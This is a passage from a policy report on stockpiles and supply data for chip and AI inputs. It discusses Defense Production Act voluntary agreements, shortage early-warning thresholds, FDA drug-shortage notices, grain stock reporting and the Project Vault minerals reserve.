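*Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), the energy secretary's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, involves officials at every stage of an agreement. The secretary must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching industry. Both must attend the meetings that develop an agreement, and the Energy Department must keep a full transcript. A federal employee must attend every later meeting to carry out the agreement. Companies must keep all related records for five years and show them to the Energy Department, the Justice Department and the FTC on request. An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

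Before an agreement takes effect, the energy secretary must certify that it is necessary. The attorney general must also find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved by less anticompetitive means, or with no agreement at all. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025) announced the first such finding. The department's 2026 notice of the same title repeated the finding for the revised agreement and describes three committees. One covers mining, conversion and enrichment; another, fuel fabrication, recycling and reactors; and the third, the workforce, supply chain and finance. A companion notice in the Federal Register (2026) approved the plans of action.

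The notices restate the legal test and describe the consortium, but they do not discuss alternatives, such as having the government collect the figures and publish totals. Readers cannot tell whether the department considered any. This omission makes the test look easier to pass than its wording implies.

By late April, the consortium had representatives from 90 companies and was planning its work in 60-day periods, according to Nuclear News' *DOE consortium begins new initiative aimed at growing fuel cycle* (2026). The Federal Register published the approved agreement on 6 July with a list of signatories that included the uranium producer Cameco and the power company Constellation, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance*. The law firm Steptoe says the Justice Department leads the monitoring, with the FTC and the Energy Department.

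Outsiders can see little of this work. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements* (2026) lists at least 26 meetings held in March 2026, all closed to protect trade secrets and commercial information. The department's rule calls for notice within ten days of a closed meeting, but this notice came out on 9 April, in time only for the meetings of 31 March. Closing the meetings was reasonable, since companies won't discuss their weaknesses in public, but late notices make it harder for people outside government to check the supervision.

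### What members may share

The Energy Department's rule does not list the data companies may share. In response to companies' questions about sharing prices, the department's *DOE DPA Consortium FAQ* (2025) says that section 708 allows some information sharing when necessary to carry out the executive order. Each committee must define its activities in a plan of action, with help from the Justice Department and the FTC. Members may therefore share information that an approved plan requires, but relevance to nuclear fuel alone is not enough.

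The November 2025 draft offered members "a safe harbor to exchange information, collaborate and adjust commercial operations" under a plan of action, according to Nuclear News' *DOE-NE opens comments on new fuel consortium agreements* (2025). PolicyRisk's *DOE Eases Up on Nuclear Pact Paperwork for Emergencies* (2025) reports that, under the draft, the department would generally avoid passing competitively sensitive information directly between members and would pool and anonymise data where feasible. The department would also ask companies that leave to delete or lock away such information, unless the law requires them to keep it.

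The rule lets a single company meet officials just to deliver or exchange information, without the usual notices and procedures, as long as the Justice Department and the FTC promptly receive a copy. This would suit a supply survey particularly well because a company could report its stocks without any competitor present, though antitrust enforcers would also see the figures.

The defence is narrower than "immunity", the word some accounts use for it. A company has to prove that it qualifies. Its action must have been part of developing or carrying out the agreement or a plan, and must fall within the approved terms. Under the wording the U.S. Congress adopted, the government must also have authorised and actively supervised the agreement, and the defence fails if the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The defence does not cover anything a company does after it leaves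 the agreement or the agreement ends.

The competition-law defence should cover two uranium enrichers that tell a committee how much spare capacity they have, if they do so under an approved plan and with an official present. It will not cover them if they phone each other that evening to discuss what they will charge a customer.

Section 708 also offers a defence against breach-of-contract suits if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out an agreement in an emergency. That could help a supplier that diverts a delivery to a plant about to shut down, but a company that routinely reported its customers' confidential data outside an emergency could not count on the defence.

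### Copying the model for chip materials

Section 708 is not limited to nuclear fuel. In June 2026 President Trump applied it to munitions, finding that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains might impair the country's defence. His determination (Federal Register, 2026) authorised the defence secretary to arrange voluntary agreements. Roque (2026) reports in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* that Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, said the aim was to let suppliers work together and "essentially collude". China's export controls and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would make it easy to write a similar finding for chip materials.

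The Commerce Department would be the natural sponsor. The nuclear rule applies only to nuclear energy companies, but a general rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates, already covers agreements in other industries. Commerce could use that rule or write its own.

The Justice Department's finding should be harder to obtain for a scheme that only pools data. A government office can collect stock figures from each company and publish a total without any agreement between competitors, which is a less anticompetitive way to reach the same result. The case for section 708 is stronger when companies need to act together. If a helium shortage left one plant with five days of gas and another with 60, their operators and suppliers would have to discuss deliveries in detail.

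Under a plan for helium, each company could report its stock, weekly use and incoming shipments to a Commerce official. The companies would see only how many days the industry's combined stock would last. If a plant's stock fell below a set level, the official would call a meeting of the companies able to help, to discuss quantities and delivery dates. A government lawyer would attend, and the plan would forbid any discussion of prices, future bids or production plans.

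The Department of Energy says the nuclear consortium is open to US companies "regardless of the location of the ultimate business owner", so the American subsidiaries of gas companies such as Linde and Air Liquide could presumably join a similar scheme. But the defence applies only to US federal and state antitrust law. Samsung and SK Hynix would still have to answer to Korean and European authorities for anything they told Micron. The model therefore suits helium, which the United States produces in quantity, better than high-bandwidth memory. Oil companies have a separate US defence for international emergency plans, under the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, but chip companies have no equivalent defence.

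Preparation time is a bigger obstacle. The nuclear plans took 11 months from executive order to approval, and Cadenazzi had been pressing for the munitions agreement for nine months before the President signed the determination. Even during the pandemic, the medical supply agreement in the Federal Register (2020) did not appear until August, five months after the national emergency began. A stoppage at a chip plant would cut deliveries of accelerators sooner than that, so the government would need to have the agreement and at least one plan on standby before a shortage.

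### When the data reach the restricting government

Companies that withhold data from their own government may still have to give much of it to the Chinese government. Under the rules on dual-use exports that took effect in December 2024, a Chinese exporter applying for a licence must submit the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and a certificate naming the end user and the end use. The commerce ministry may ask for other documents and has 45 working days to decide. Foreign buyers have to supply much of the information because the exporter does not know what happens to the goods after delivery.

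After China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, some companies reported that the commerce ministry or its local offices had asked them for much more than the certificate, including production details, customer lists and photographs of their factories. Western companies also said that Chinese officials had warned them not to build up stocks. If the ministry knows that a magnet maker uses 10 tonnes of an alloy a month, it can license only that amount, leaving the company nothing to stockpile in case supplies are cut off.

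China may therefore know more about a foreign company's exposure than that company's own government. An American or European agency could narrow the gap by asking companies for copies of what they submit with licence applications. The Chinese ministry already has these data, so sharing them with the agency would not weaken a company's bargaining position with China. The copies would also show the agency which industries China is asking about.

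Chinese law also restricts the disclosure of data abroad. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A serious violation can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of a business licence. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests". That phrase is broad enough to worry people who research suppliers of a controlled metal.

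A voluntary survey by a statistics office may fall outside Article 36, because the office is not a law enforcement body. Sharing data with the Bureau of Industry and Security is far riskier, because it investigates export violations. A company with a refinery in China would be safer reporting only what its offices elsewhere already know, such as orders, deliveries and stocks outside the country. It might have to leave out the Chinese refinery's name, which is the information an agency most needs to find out whether three suppliers depend on the same plant.

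## Turning data into early warning

Data on a plant's stocks helps an agency only if someone notices when those stocks are dangerously low. An early warning is a notice, given while there is still time to act, that supply is likely to fail. It requires an indicator to watch, a threshold that triggers an alarm, a named person to receive the alarm, and a response agreed in advance.

Governments often have an indicator but little else they need for early warning. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for instance, publishes an index of pressure on global supply chains. It combines 27 monthly measures of transport costs and manufacturing conditions, according to the White House's *2021–2024 Quadrennial Supply Chain Review* (2024). By late 2021 the index was more than four standard deviations above its historical average. It helps economists explain inflation, but a ban on gallium exports would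 hardly move it. Purchasing managers can't tell from it which part will run out, and officials don't have to do anything when it rises.

### Setting the threshold

The warning threshold for stocks, measured in days of supply, should be at least as long as the response takes. Suppose a chip plant needs 10 days to agree a contract with a new helium supplier and another 45 days to receive the helium. If the plant reports its stock weekly, the agency's figure may be seven days old. The alarm should go off when the reported stock falls to 62 days of supply (45 + 10 + 7). With monthly reports, the threshold would have to be about 85 days, and many plants with no supply problem would set off the alarm.

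The alarm should go to one official, who has a deputy and phones the plant within a working day. If the plant confirms the problem, the official calls the suppliers that could help. If an agency has to work out who is responsible once the alarm has been raised, it should add the days this takes to the threshold too.

Days of cover start to fall only once deliveries have slowed. Other indicators move earlier but are wrong more often. For example, a Chinese export licence still undecided after the official limit of 45 working days is a natural trigger for a call. One late licence may mean only that a document is missing, but late licences at five companies in the same month probably mean a change of policy, which no single company could see from its own applications.

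### False alarms and missed shortages

A lower threshold for raising an alarm catches more shortages but produces more false alarms. Suppose an agency checks 15 inputs every month for five years, making 900 checks, and a shortage follows 20 of them. A sensitive rule catches 90 per cent of the shortages but raises false alarms on 10 per cent of the other 880 checks. A strict rule catches 60 per cent of the shortages and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of the other checks. A missed shortage costs $20 million, while one caught in time costs only the response to the alarm. These rates and costs are illustrative.

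| | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shortages caught | 18 | 12 |
| Shortages missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 88 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 17% | 40% |
| Total cost if each alarm costs $50,000 | $45 million | $162 million |
| Total cost if each alarm costs $5 million | $570 million | $310 million |

If an alarm leads only to some phone calls, the sensitive rule is much better, even though five out of six of its alarms are false. If each alarm leads to a public announcement that makes buyers hoard, the strict rule is better. In this example, the strict rule becomes the better choice once responding to an alarm costs more than about $1.6 million.

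An agency can get most of the benefits of both sensitive and strict warning rules by working in two stages. A sensitive rule triggers a private check, and the agency takes expensive action only if the check confirms a problem. American regulators handle medicine shortages in much the same way.

### Notices of medicine shortages

Until 2012, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not require manufacturers to report most impending shortages. A law passed that July requires makers of most prescription drugs for life-threatening or debilitating conditions to report a permanent halt in production, or an interruption likely to disrupt supply, six months ahead if they can. FDA's *SOPP 8506* (2025), the procedure for vaccines, blood products and other biological medicines, gives a company that could not foresee the problem until five business days after production stops to report it. The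 notice names the product and the company, gives the reason, and estimates how long an interruption will last.

The CARES Act, a 2020 pandemic relief law, extended the duty to interruptions in the supply of active ingredients. It also required manufacturers to report their annual output of each drug and keep plans for managing supply risks.

A few weeks' notice matters because drug stocks may last only slightly longer than it can take to raise output elsewhere. A manufacturer told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that drug makers typically hold two to three months of stock, wholesalers about one month, and hospitals a few weeks (*Drug Shortages*, 2014). That is roughly four months in total. Other manufacturers said that raising output elsewhere could take up to three months. A rival may just be able to fill the gap if the FDA hears on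 the day a plant stops, but there will probably be a shortage if it hears six weeks later.

FDA staff first check whether the threat of a shortage is real by comparing the drug's past sales with stock levels and production schedules they request from its manufacturers. They do not list a drug publicly until they have confirmed a shortage, to avoid hoarding, according to FDA's *Drug Shortage Management* (2024).

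The FDA cannot order a company to make a drug, but it controls many of the approvals that hold production back. In 2025 it sped up its review of 224 submissions, such as requests to use a new factory or supplier, and prioritized 10 inspections. It relaxed its rules in 78 instances, sometimes letting a company sell a drug containing particles if it supplied a filter, according to the FDA's *Drug Shortages CY 2025*. In one earlier case, the agency learned that a company was about to stop making a drug for shingles and chickenpox and persuaded another manufacturer to produce more.

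Very little of this depends on punishment. The FDA sends a letter to a company that fails to report, and normally publishes it along with the company's reply. It has sent only 11 of these letters since 2014, and none in 2024 or 2025.

### How much the notices achieved

The FDA's own counts look like a triumph.

| Year | New shortages | Shortages prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 251 | 195 |
| 2012 | 117 | 282 |
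| 2023 | 55 | 236 |
| 2024 | 15 | 283 |
| 2025 | 4 | 330 |

The FDA (2011) reported that it had helped prevent only 38 drug shortages in 2010, before the wider duty took effect. New shortages levelled off at 51 in 2019 and 43 in 2020, according to the American Hospital Association.

The FDA counts a shortage as "prevented" if it received a notice, judged a shortage likely and took specific action, and the shortage did not occur. The agency therefore judges both whether there would have been a shortage without it and whether it succeeded. It also counts each package size and concentration separately, so preventing shortages of the 250 ml and 500 ml bags of one drug counts as two. When GAO grouped versions of the same drug together, the total fell from 195 to 89 for 2011 and from 282 to 154 for 2012. If the same proportions held in 2025, that year's total of 330 would fall to between 150 and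 180. The same drug can also count as a prevented shortage in spring and an actual one in autumn.

The count of new drug shortages depends on definitions too. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists found 89 in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New drug shortages hit 20-year low*, while the FDA found four. The two ways of counting nearly agreed in 2011, when University of Utah figures, which use a broad definition like the pharmacists', showed 255 new shortages and the FDA's showed 251. By 2025 the broad count had fallen by about 65 per cent and the FDA's by 98 per cent. The decline is real, but the pharmacists' figure is probably closer to what hospitals experience.

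Notices from manufacturers contributed to the early fall in new drug shortages. After a presidential order in October 2011 called for earlier reporting, the number of notices rose sixfold, and new shortages halved the next year. But the FDA also put more resources into shortages at the same time, and GAO found that faster reviews may also have contributed, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Priority Reviews May Have Helped Reduce New Drug Shortages*. The latest fall is harder to attribute to notices. Manufacturers sent 1,459 in 2024, according to FDA's *Drug Shortages CY 2024*, and 1,424 in 2025, yet new shortages dropped from 15 to 4.

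*Alleviating Drug Shortages*, by Junghee Lee and three other researchers, provides better evidence because it measured how long shortages lasted. It used American records from 2010 to 2015 and Canadian ones from 2017 to 2019, when Canada introduced a similar duty. Under the duty, supply recovered sooner and drugs were short for fewer days a year. The effect was largest where two manufacturers had similar shares of the market, according to Ryan (2022), in *Operational transparency mandates help reduce pharmaceutical drug shortages, research finds*. Once a stoppage became known, the rival had a reason to produce more, and the company in trouble had a reason to recover quickly before it lost its customers. The effect was weaker where one manufacturer dominated, because it had no rival to step in, or where there were ten, because each had too little at stake.

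For AI inputs, this suggests that compulsory notices would help most with goods that several large companies sell, such as industrial gases. They would do little for lithography machines, since only ASML makes the most advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory has three makers, but even with early notice, a maker could not cover a rival's shortfall if its own factories were already full.

Notices have done much less to end shortages that already exist. The FDA still listed 93 at the end of 2025. Shortages now last five years on average, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*, and 39 per cent of the drugs in short supply have been scarce for more than five years, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *USP*. Many are old generic injections that earn manufacturers too little to justify a second factory or better equipment. The FDA cannot change that, as GAO's *Drug Shortages*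 (2025) points out, although other agencies could buy drugs or pay for production. The Department of Health and Human Services had created a post to coordinate such work, but told GAO that the post would end in May 2025 when its funding ran out.

The pharmacists' count of active shortages has since risen for three quarters in a row, reaching 227 in the second quarter of 2026, though that is well below the peak of 323 in early 2024, according to AJMC (2026). Ifosfamide, a chemotherapy drug, is among those newly in shortage, after a key supplier had quality problems.

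### Publishing grain stocks

The FDA keeps most warnings private, but governments chose to publish them for grain. Between late 2007 and spring 2008, the price of Thai rice roughly tripled despite a good world harvest, largely because exporting countries banned exports and importers rushed to buy. Wheat prices jumped again in 2010 when Russia stopped exports after a drought. In 2011 the G20, a group of large economies, set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) to give governments a shared picture of supplies before they reacted.

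AMIS covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its members are the G20 countries and several other large producers and importers, and its secretariat is at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome. It publishes a report ten times a year with forecasts of harvests, use, trade and stocks. If the market looks dangerous, senior officials can meet in a Rapid Response Forum, which can discuss export bans but cannot forbid them.

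It is hard to tell whether AMIS has made prices steadier. When drought ruined much of the American maize crop in 2012, governments did not repeat the export bans of 2008, and supporters of AMIS give it part of the credit. But rice was plentiful that year, so governments had less reason to panic. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 20 countries restricted food exports even though AMIS was publishing figures throughout. Good data can help a government that overestimates a shortage correct its mistake, but they don't stop one that wants to keep food at home before an election.

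AMIS also depends on what its members disclose, and China, which holds a large part of the world's grain, does not publish its total stocks. Analysts have to calculate them as what is left over:

closing stock = opening stock + harvest + imports − use − exports

Any error in a stock estimate carries forward to the next year. If analysts underestimate the harvest by 10 million tonnes a year, after ten years their estimate of the stock will be 100 million tonnes too low. Something like this happened with maize. In 2018 China revised its harvest figures for the previous decade, and that November the US Department of Agriculture raised its estimate of Chinese stocks from under 60 million tonnes to more than 200 million. Its estimate of world stocks nearly doubled in a month because of the revision.

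China is the main producer of gallium and rare earths, and also the country most likely to keep its stocks of them secret. Importing countries could still publish their combined stocks, which would show how long they could manage without Chinese deliveries. China's commerce ministry would also want to know this, so a broad range would be safer than an exact number.

### Warning systems for chips and minerals

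| System | Data | Trigger | Timely warning publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act | Market indicators, voluntary company data | A national authority learns of a serious risk | None |
| South Korea | Imports, prices, reports from abroad | Signs of trouble in a listed item | Urea in 2023, in part |
| Pentagon price model | Production costs, supply and demand | None | None |

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, requires the European Commission to map the chip supply chain and choose indicators to monitor. National authorities monitor the companies in their own countries. An authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption must alert the Commission, which then calls a meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, where the member states sit. The board can discuss joint purchases or advise on declaring a crisis, which would make stronger powers available. In 2023 the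 Commission also opened a pilot alert system through which companies could report disruptions themselves.

The system has someone to receive warnings and the outline of a response, but the trigger is weak. "Serious" disruption has no numerical threshold, so each authority has to judge for itself. Because a false alarm would summon 27 governments to a meeting, officials are encouraged to wait until they are sure. The data are also limited, because companies need not supply stock figures until there is a crisis.

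The Commission consulted on revising the Act in autumn 2025. To improve early warning, a revised law would need to make manufacturers report interruptions, as American drug makers do. It would also need to give the Commission a simple first step, such as calling the companies concerned, before it convenes the board. A short list of chips with agreed limits for days of cover would help more than another general map of the industry.

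South Korea built its early warning system after a urea shortage in 2021. That October, China began inspecting urea before export, which in practice stopped most shipments. Korea bought about 97 per cent of its industrial urea from China, and diesel lorries need a urea solution to clean their exhaust. The Chinese notice was public, but the Korean government treated it as a fertiliser matter and did not begin an emergency response until early November, when drivers were already queuing for the solution. It then sent a military aircraft to Australia to fetch more.

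The information had been available, but nobody had the job of working out how a Chinese customs rule would affect Korean lorries. The government responded with an early warning system for about 4,000 imported goods that come largely from one country. Ministries track import volumes and prices, and embassies and trade offices report changes in foreign rules. With a list that long, even a 2 per cent monthly false-alarm rate would give officials 80 false alarms to check. The government later chose a few hundred of the items for closer attention.

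The new system faced a test in late 2023, when Chinese customs again held up urea shipments to Korea. This time the government reacted within days, announced that the country had about three months' supply, and decided to enlarge its public reserve. Some drivers still stocked up, but the country avoided a repeat of 2021. The existing stock probably mattered more than the warning, which came only after China had stopped the cargoes. Korea had also failed to act on a more gradual warning. China's share of its urea imports fell to about two-thirds in 2022, then climbed back to around 90 per cent in 2023 because Chinese urea was cheaper.

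The Pentagon's model for this slower kind of danger is Open Price Exploration for National Security (OPEN), which its research agency, DARPA, launched in 2023. OPEN estimates what a metal should cost based on labour, processing and other inputs, and forecasts supply and demand. It uses public and commercial data and does not predict the prices of publicly traded assets, according to DARPA (2023). It is meant for metals such as gallium and germanium, which trade so rarely that buyers have little idea whether a Chinese price reflects the market.

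Suppose the model estimates that a metal costs $400 a kilogram to produce, and Chinese sellers charge $250. If the estimate is right, other producers will lose money and may close, leaving buyers with only one source in a few years. That is a useful warning for a government deciding whether to support a refinery. It is less useful for predicting an export ban, since the cost of producing gallium did not change when China stopped sales to the United States in December 2024. The supply forecasts might predict bans better if they include the chance of a political decision.

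The London Metal Exchange has pointed out that its prices come from real transactions and that traders settle its contracts by delivering metal (BusinessLIVE, *Pentagon plans AI-based program to estimate prices of critical minerals*, 2024). This is a fair objection to using AI to estimate the price of copper, but gallium has no such market.

The Critical Minerals Forum, a non-profit, is taking over the model. Its members include Volkswagen, the rare-earth producer MP Materials and the defence contractor RTX, according to *Pentagon’s AI metals program goes private*, which described the move in 2025. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in early 2026 put the transfer a year later. The forum wants to help manufacturers sign contracts with Western mines. It has no duty to warn anyone, and no government has to act when the gap between the two prices reaches a certain size.

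The Trump administration now also plans to base reference prices for germanium, gallium, antimony and tungsten on the OPEN model, and to defend those prices with adjustable tariffs across a trade bloc of more than 50 countries. *AI Reconstructs Critical Minerals Pricing* (Li, 2026) identifies the bloc as the Forum on Resource Geopolitics and Economic Security. This plan could make the model a less reliable source of information. Oliver Friesen, whose company is developing two tungsten mines in Nevada, told Reuters that he would want any reference price to be above the cost of production in the United States. Mining companies know those costs better than anyone, and they have good reason to overstate them once tariffs depend on the figures they report.

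## Building stockpiles: who buys, who pays and what is disclosed

A warning helps a factory only if it has stock to use while it looks for new supplies. Its days of cover (stock divided by the daily shortfall) depend on how much it holds and how much still arrives. Two companies with equal stocks can therefore have very different days of cover, and the company with more cover may not want anyone to know.

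### Why a well-stocked factory may hide its stock

Suppose two factories, A and B, each use 100 units of a gas a day and hold 3,000 units in stock. A conflict then cuts off 90 per cent of A's supply and 10 per cent of B's.

| | Stock | Daily shortfall | Days of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3,000 | 90 | 33 |
| B alone | 3,000 | 10 | 300 |
| A and B with pooled stocks | 6,000 | 100 | 60 |

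Pooling gives A almost four more weeks of supply, but B loses eight months. B therefore has a good reason to report less than it holds if it expects officials to ask it to share.

The gain from pooling depends on how long the disruption lasts. If supplies return after 60 days, pooling lets both factories run at full output throughout, using 12,000 units. Without pooling, they would use only 9,600, and 2,400 units would sit in B's warehouse while A was nearly at a standstill. If the disruption lasts 300 days, the factories use 36,000 units in total whether they pool or not, and pooling only changes how they are divided. Nobody knows at the start how long the disruption will last, so B's reluctance to pool can be ordinary prudence.

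Companies will agree more readily to pool their stocks before a cut-off, when neither knows whether it will be A or B. They can also keep their own stocks and pay into a new, shared one. In a public-private reserve, government finances part of the stockpile and paying companies may draw from it. The United States began setting one up in 2026.

### How Project Vault works

The US government already had a stockpile of minerals for defence, but none for civilian manufacturers. In 2025 Ford had to halt production of its Explorer for lack of rare earths, according to CSIS's *Project Vault*. On 2 February 2026 President Trump announced a civilian reserve, Project Vault. The same day, the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal agency that normally finances American exports, approved a loan of up to $10 billion for the reserve. Bloomberg's *Trump Launches $12 Billion Minerals Stockpile to Counter China*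 (2026) reports a 15-year loan term and $1.67 billion in private capital, which later accounts round up to $2 billion.

A private company, VaultCo, runs the reserve. Brett Lambert, a former Pentagon official, has been VaultCo's executive chairman since July, according to EXIM's *Brett Lambert Announced as Executive Chairman of Vault* (2026).

A manufacturer that joins tells VaultCo which materials, grades and quantities it wants and commits to buying them at a set price. VaultCo uses the borrowed money to have a commodity trader buy and store them. The manufacturer pays a commitment fee, the storage costs and the interest on the loan. CSIS explains that most of these charges accumulate over the life of the commitment, so the manufacturer pays little until it withdraws material.

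Wood Mackenzie's *Trump administration's US$12bn Project Vault offers short-term supply buffer* estimates that warehousing, insurance and finance may cost more than $1 billion a year, or about 8 per cent of the reserve's $12 billion. At that rate, a company with $10 million of gallium in the reserve would owe about $830,000 for the first year. If the charges compounded, the company's total bill after five years, including the metal, would be nearly $15 million. The stock could still be worth the expense. If it would save a plant from 20 idle days at $2 million a day during a supply cut-off, it would justify the annual charge once the chance of such a cut-off exceeded about 2 per cent a year.

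Each year a manufacturer may withdraw a set amount from the stockpile for ordinary use, provided it puts the same amount back. In a major disruption, it may take everything it has reserved, under conditions agreed in advance. Bloomberg reports that companies commit to repurchasing the same quantity at the same price, which officials hope will dampen price swings. Raw material can also be sent to a refinery and returned in a more useful form, according to Reuters' *US Project Vault aims to close first funding tranche soon, official says* (2026).

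VaultCo can buy its first stocks anywhere, including China. When it replaces them, it is to prefer American producers, then allied ones, even if the American material costs more (Deaux and Attwood, 2026, *US critical mineral inventory plan includes buying China metals*). The plan makes sense because China is the only large seller of some metals. But the reserve then needs China's cooperation to protect against China cutting off supply. VaultCo could hardly buy gallium in China unnoticed, because exporters must name the end user when they apply for a licence.

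Even a full reserve would not last long. Wood Mackenzie calculates that $12 billion spread over 44 minerals would cover about 45 days of American demand, short of the 60-day target. If all imports of a metal stopped, that stock would run out before the Chinese ministry's deadline for deciding on a single licence, which is 45 working days, or about nine weeks. If only half the imports stopped and the country had no other source, the stock would last 90 days.

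### The first commitments

In September 2026 the Swiss-based traders Glencore and Mercuria joined Project Vault, the US minerals stockpile, with $500 million each, but news reports disagree about whose money it is. Mishra (2026) reported in *Mercuria pledges $500m to Project Vault minerals initiative* that Mercuria had pledged its share, and Baskaran (2026), in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, likewise described the two traders as committing $1 billion. Jamasmie (2026), in *Glencore to help build US minerals stockpile with $500M government financing*, reported instead that Glencore had received a commitment from the Export-Import Bank. Both descriptions would be accurate if the traders are borrowing from the bank and promising to spend the money on minerals for the stockpile. In that case the $1 billion would not be extra private capital.

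VaultCo's next step was to lend manufacturers money to buy materials. In an October interview, Lambert said that it would probably announce loans totaling several hundred million dollars, and possibly $1 billion. More than a dozen companies would be in the first group, and about a dozen more would follow soon after. A Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026), reported that VaultCo was talking to over 70 companies, including sellers. *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry* (Jamasmie, 2026) also reported the planned loans. Even $1 billion would be only a tenth of what the bank has agreed to lend.

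### Chip materials and AI companies in the reserve

VaultCo has not published a list of what it holds, so outsiders know only what it is allowed to hold. All 60 minerals on the US Geological Survey's list are eligible, including gallium and germanium. The bank's chairman, John Jovanovic, expects a focus on rare earths and niche metals such as gallium, according to Attwood in *US mineral stockpile to be open to all traders, Ex-Im Bank says*. Lambert said that no single mineral stood out in manufacturers' requests, but that he was surprised by how precisely they specified the magnets, powders and alloys they wanted. Helium and neon are not on the Survey's list, and memory and finished chips are not minerals, so the reserve omits several of the inputs whose loss would stop a chip plant soonest.

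Google is the only leading AI developer that officials have linked to the reserve. Bloomberg listed it as a participant, while Axios' *What to watch in new Trump $12 billion critical-minerals plan* described it only as interested. The announcement by EXIM (2026) did not mention Google, but named the battery maker Clarios, GE Vernova, Western Digital and Boeing and said there were "many more". GE Vernova makes turbines and grid equipment, and Western Digital makes hard drives used in data centres, so the reserve could help AI companies indirectly. No maker of AI chips has said it is taking part, but one may have joined without announcing it, since VaultCo does not plan to name its first borrowers.

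Google's membership would do little to protect its chip supply. Google designs AI accelerators but buys hardly any gallium itself, and TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan. Under the published plans, the reserve would hold materials in the United States for American manufacturers, so VaultCo would have to let a member send its share to a foreign supplier to protect Google's accelerators. CSIS reports that the reserve could later open to allies, which might make that easier.

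### Who learns what a manufacturer needs

A company that joins has to reveal much of what the 2021 chip survey struggled to find out.

| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| VaultCo | Each member's materials, grades and quantities |
| Traders | The orders they fill and the stocks in their warehouses |
| Export-Import Bank | How VaultCo spends the loan, and what its board discusses |
| Congress | What the bank and VaultCo tell it |
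| The public | Possibly which minerals members want, but not how much |

Companies probably exaggerate less in these figures than in survey answers, because they have to pay for whatever they list. Buyers answering the Commerce Department in 2021 could exaggerate their needs for free. But a request to VaultCo shows only what a company wants someone else to store. A chipmaker might order no gallium because it already has a year's supply, or because it has never considered the risk.

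VaultCo has not announced any plan to share these figures with an office that watches for shortages, but it could send one the total requested for each mineral without naming members. A sudden rise in requests for germanium, for example, might mean that several companies were having trouble with the same supplier.

Northey (2026) reported in *Trump's mineral stockpile takes shape* that the bank has a seat on VaultCo's board but no vote. Congress has no direct oversight of the reserve. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants the bank to have a vote and VaultCo to disclose more. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations told Northey that the bank's contracts should let it see into the operation, and that this was probably as much oversight as a private structure would allow. That may be enough to protect the loan, but it does not oblige anyone to use the data to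 prevent shortages.

### Objections to the reserve

In October 2026 the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents defence contractors, warned that the reserve could bid against its members for scarce metals and make prices more volatile. The bank replied that it was a "shock absorber for American manufacturers" and would not compete with them, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). Wood Mackenzie puts the reserve's purchases below 1 per cent of world demand for most metals and at up to 3 per cent for smaller markets such as antimony, which partly supports the bank's position.

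During an export ban, however, purchases should be compared with the supply still on sale to American buyers rather than with world demand. If that supply were only a tenth of the world's output, a purchase equal to 1 per cent of world demand would take a tenth of it. The contractors' warning is therefore right about buying in a shortage but much less convincing when metal is plentiful. VaultCo could address most of their concern with a rule against buying any metal whose deliveries have fallen sharply.

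Traders pose a different problem, because they profit from the price swings that the reserve is supposed to reduce. A trader who learns that VaultCo wants 20 tonnes of gallium could buy five tonnes first. If VaultCo's order then raised the price by $80 a kilogram, the trader could sell its metal for $400,000 more than it paid. Jovanovic's past role as a director at Mercuria adds to the suspicion.

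Jovanovic told Attwood that any trader could take part and that the bank had no preferred suppliers, although three trading firms had helped test the design. But Deaux and Attwood report that VaultCo plans to give each order to a specialist in that metal, without open bidding. This keeps news of the order from spreading through a small market and starting a scramble, but it also leaves VaultCo with no rival offers to compare. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* noted that three months after the launch there were still no published rules on sourcing or on when to release stocks. Banning traders from dealing in a metal on their own account while they fill an order for it, and auditing them for compliance, would answer more of the criticism than opening the scheme to all traders does.

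The Center on Global Energy Policy also doubts that enough companies will join. Small manufacturers are often more exposed to shortages than Boeing is but less able to pay the fees. Big members could also fill the reserve with metals that hardly need stockpiling. A 60-day supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion, about 40 per cent of the budget, although copper has a large world market that China does not control. Analysts at TD Cowen, quoted by Axios, expect Chinese sellers to adjust their prices, leaving companies with less to gain from joining. Talks with 70 companies show interest, but it won't be clear how many small firms are willing to pay until they sign commitments.

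A public reserve may also replace private stocks instead of adding to them. Bloomberg describes the reserve as sparing manufacturers the need to keep their own stocks. Suppose a company holds 60 days of a metal, reserves another 60 days with VaultCo, and then lets its own stock fall to 20. The country has paid for 60 more days of supply, but the total has risen by only 20 days, from 60 to 80.

Jovanovic thinks companies have little spare stock to replace, because shareholders do not reward them for holding it. The Commerce Department's 2021 survey suggests the same is true of chips, at least those that are hardest to get. Nobody has published comparable figures for gallium or germanium. To find out, VaultCo would have to ask companies for their stock levels before they join and each year afterwards. It could also require members to keep a minimum stock of their own.

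### Japan's state-supported stocks

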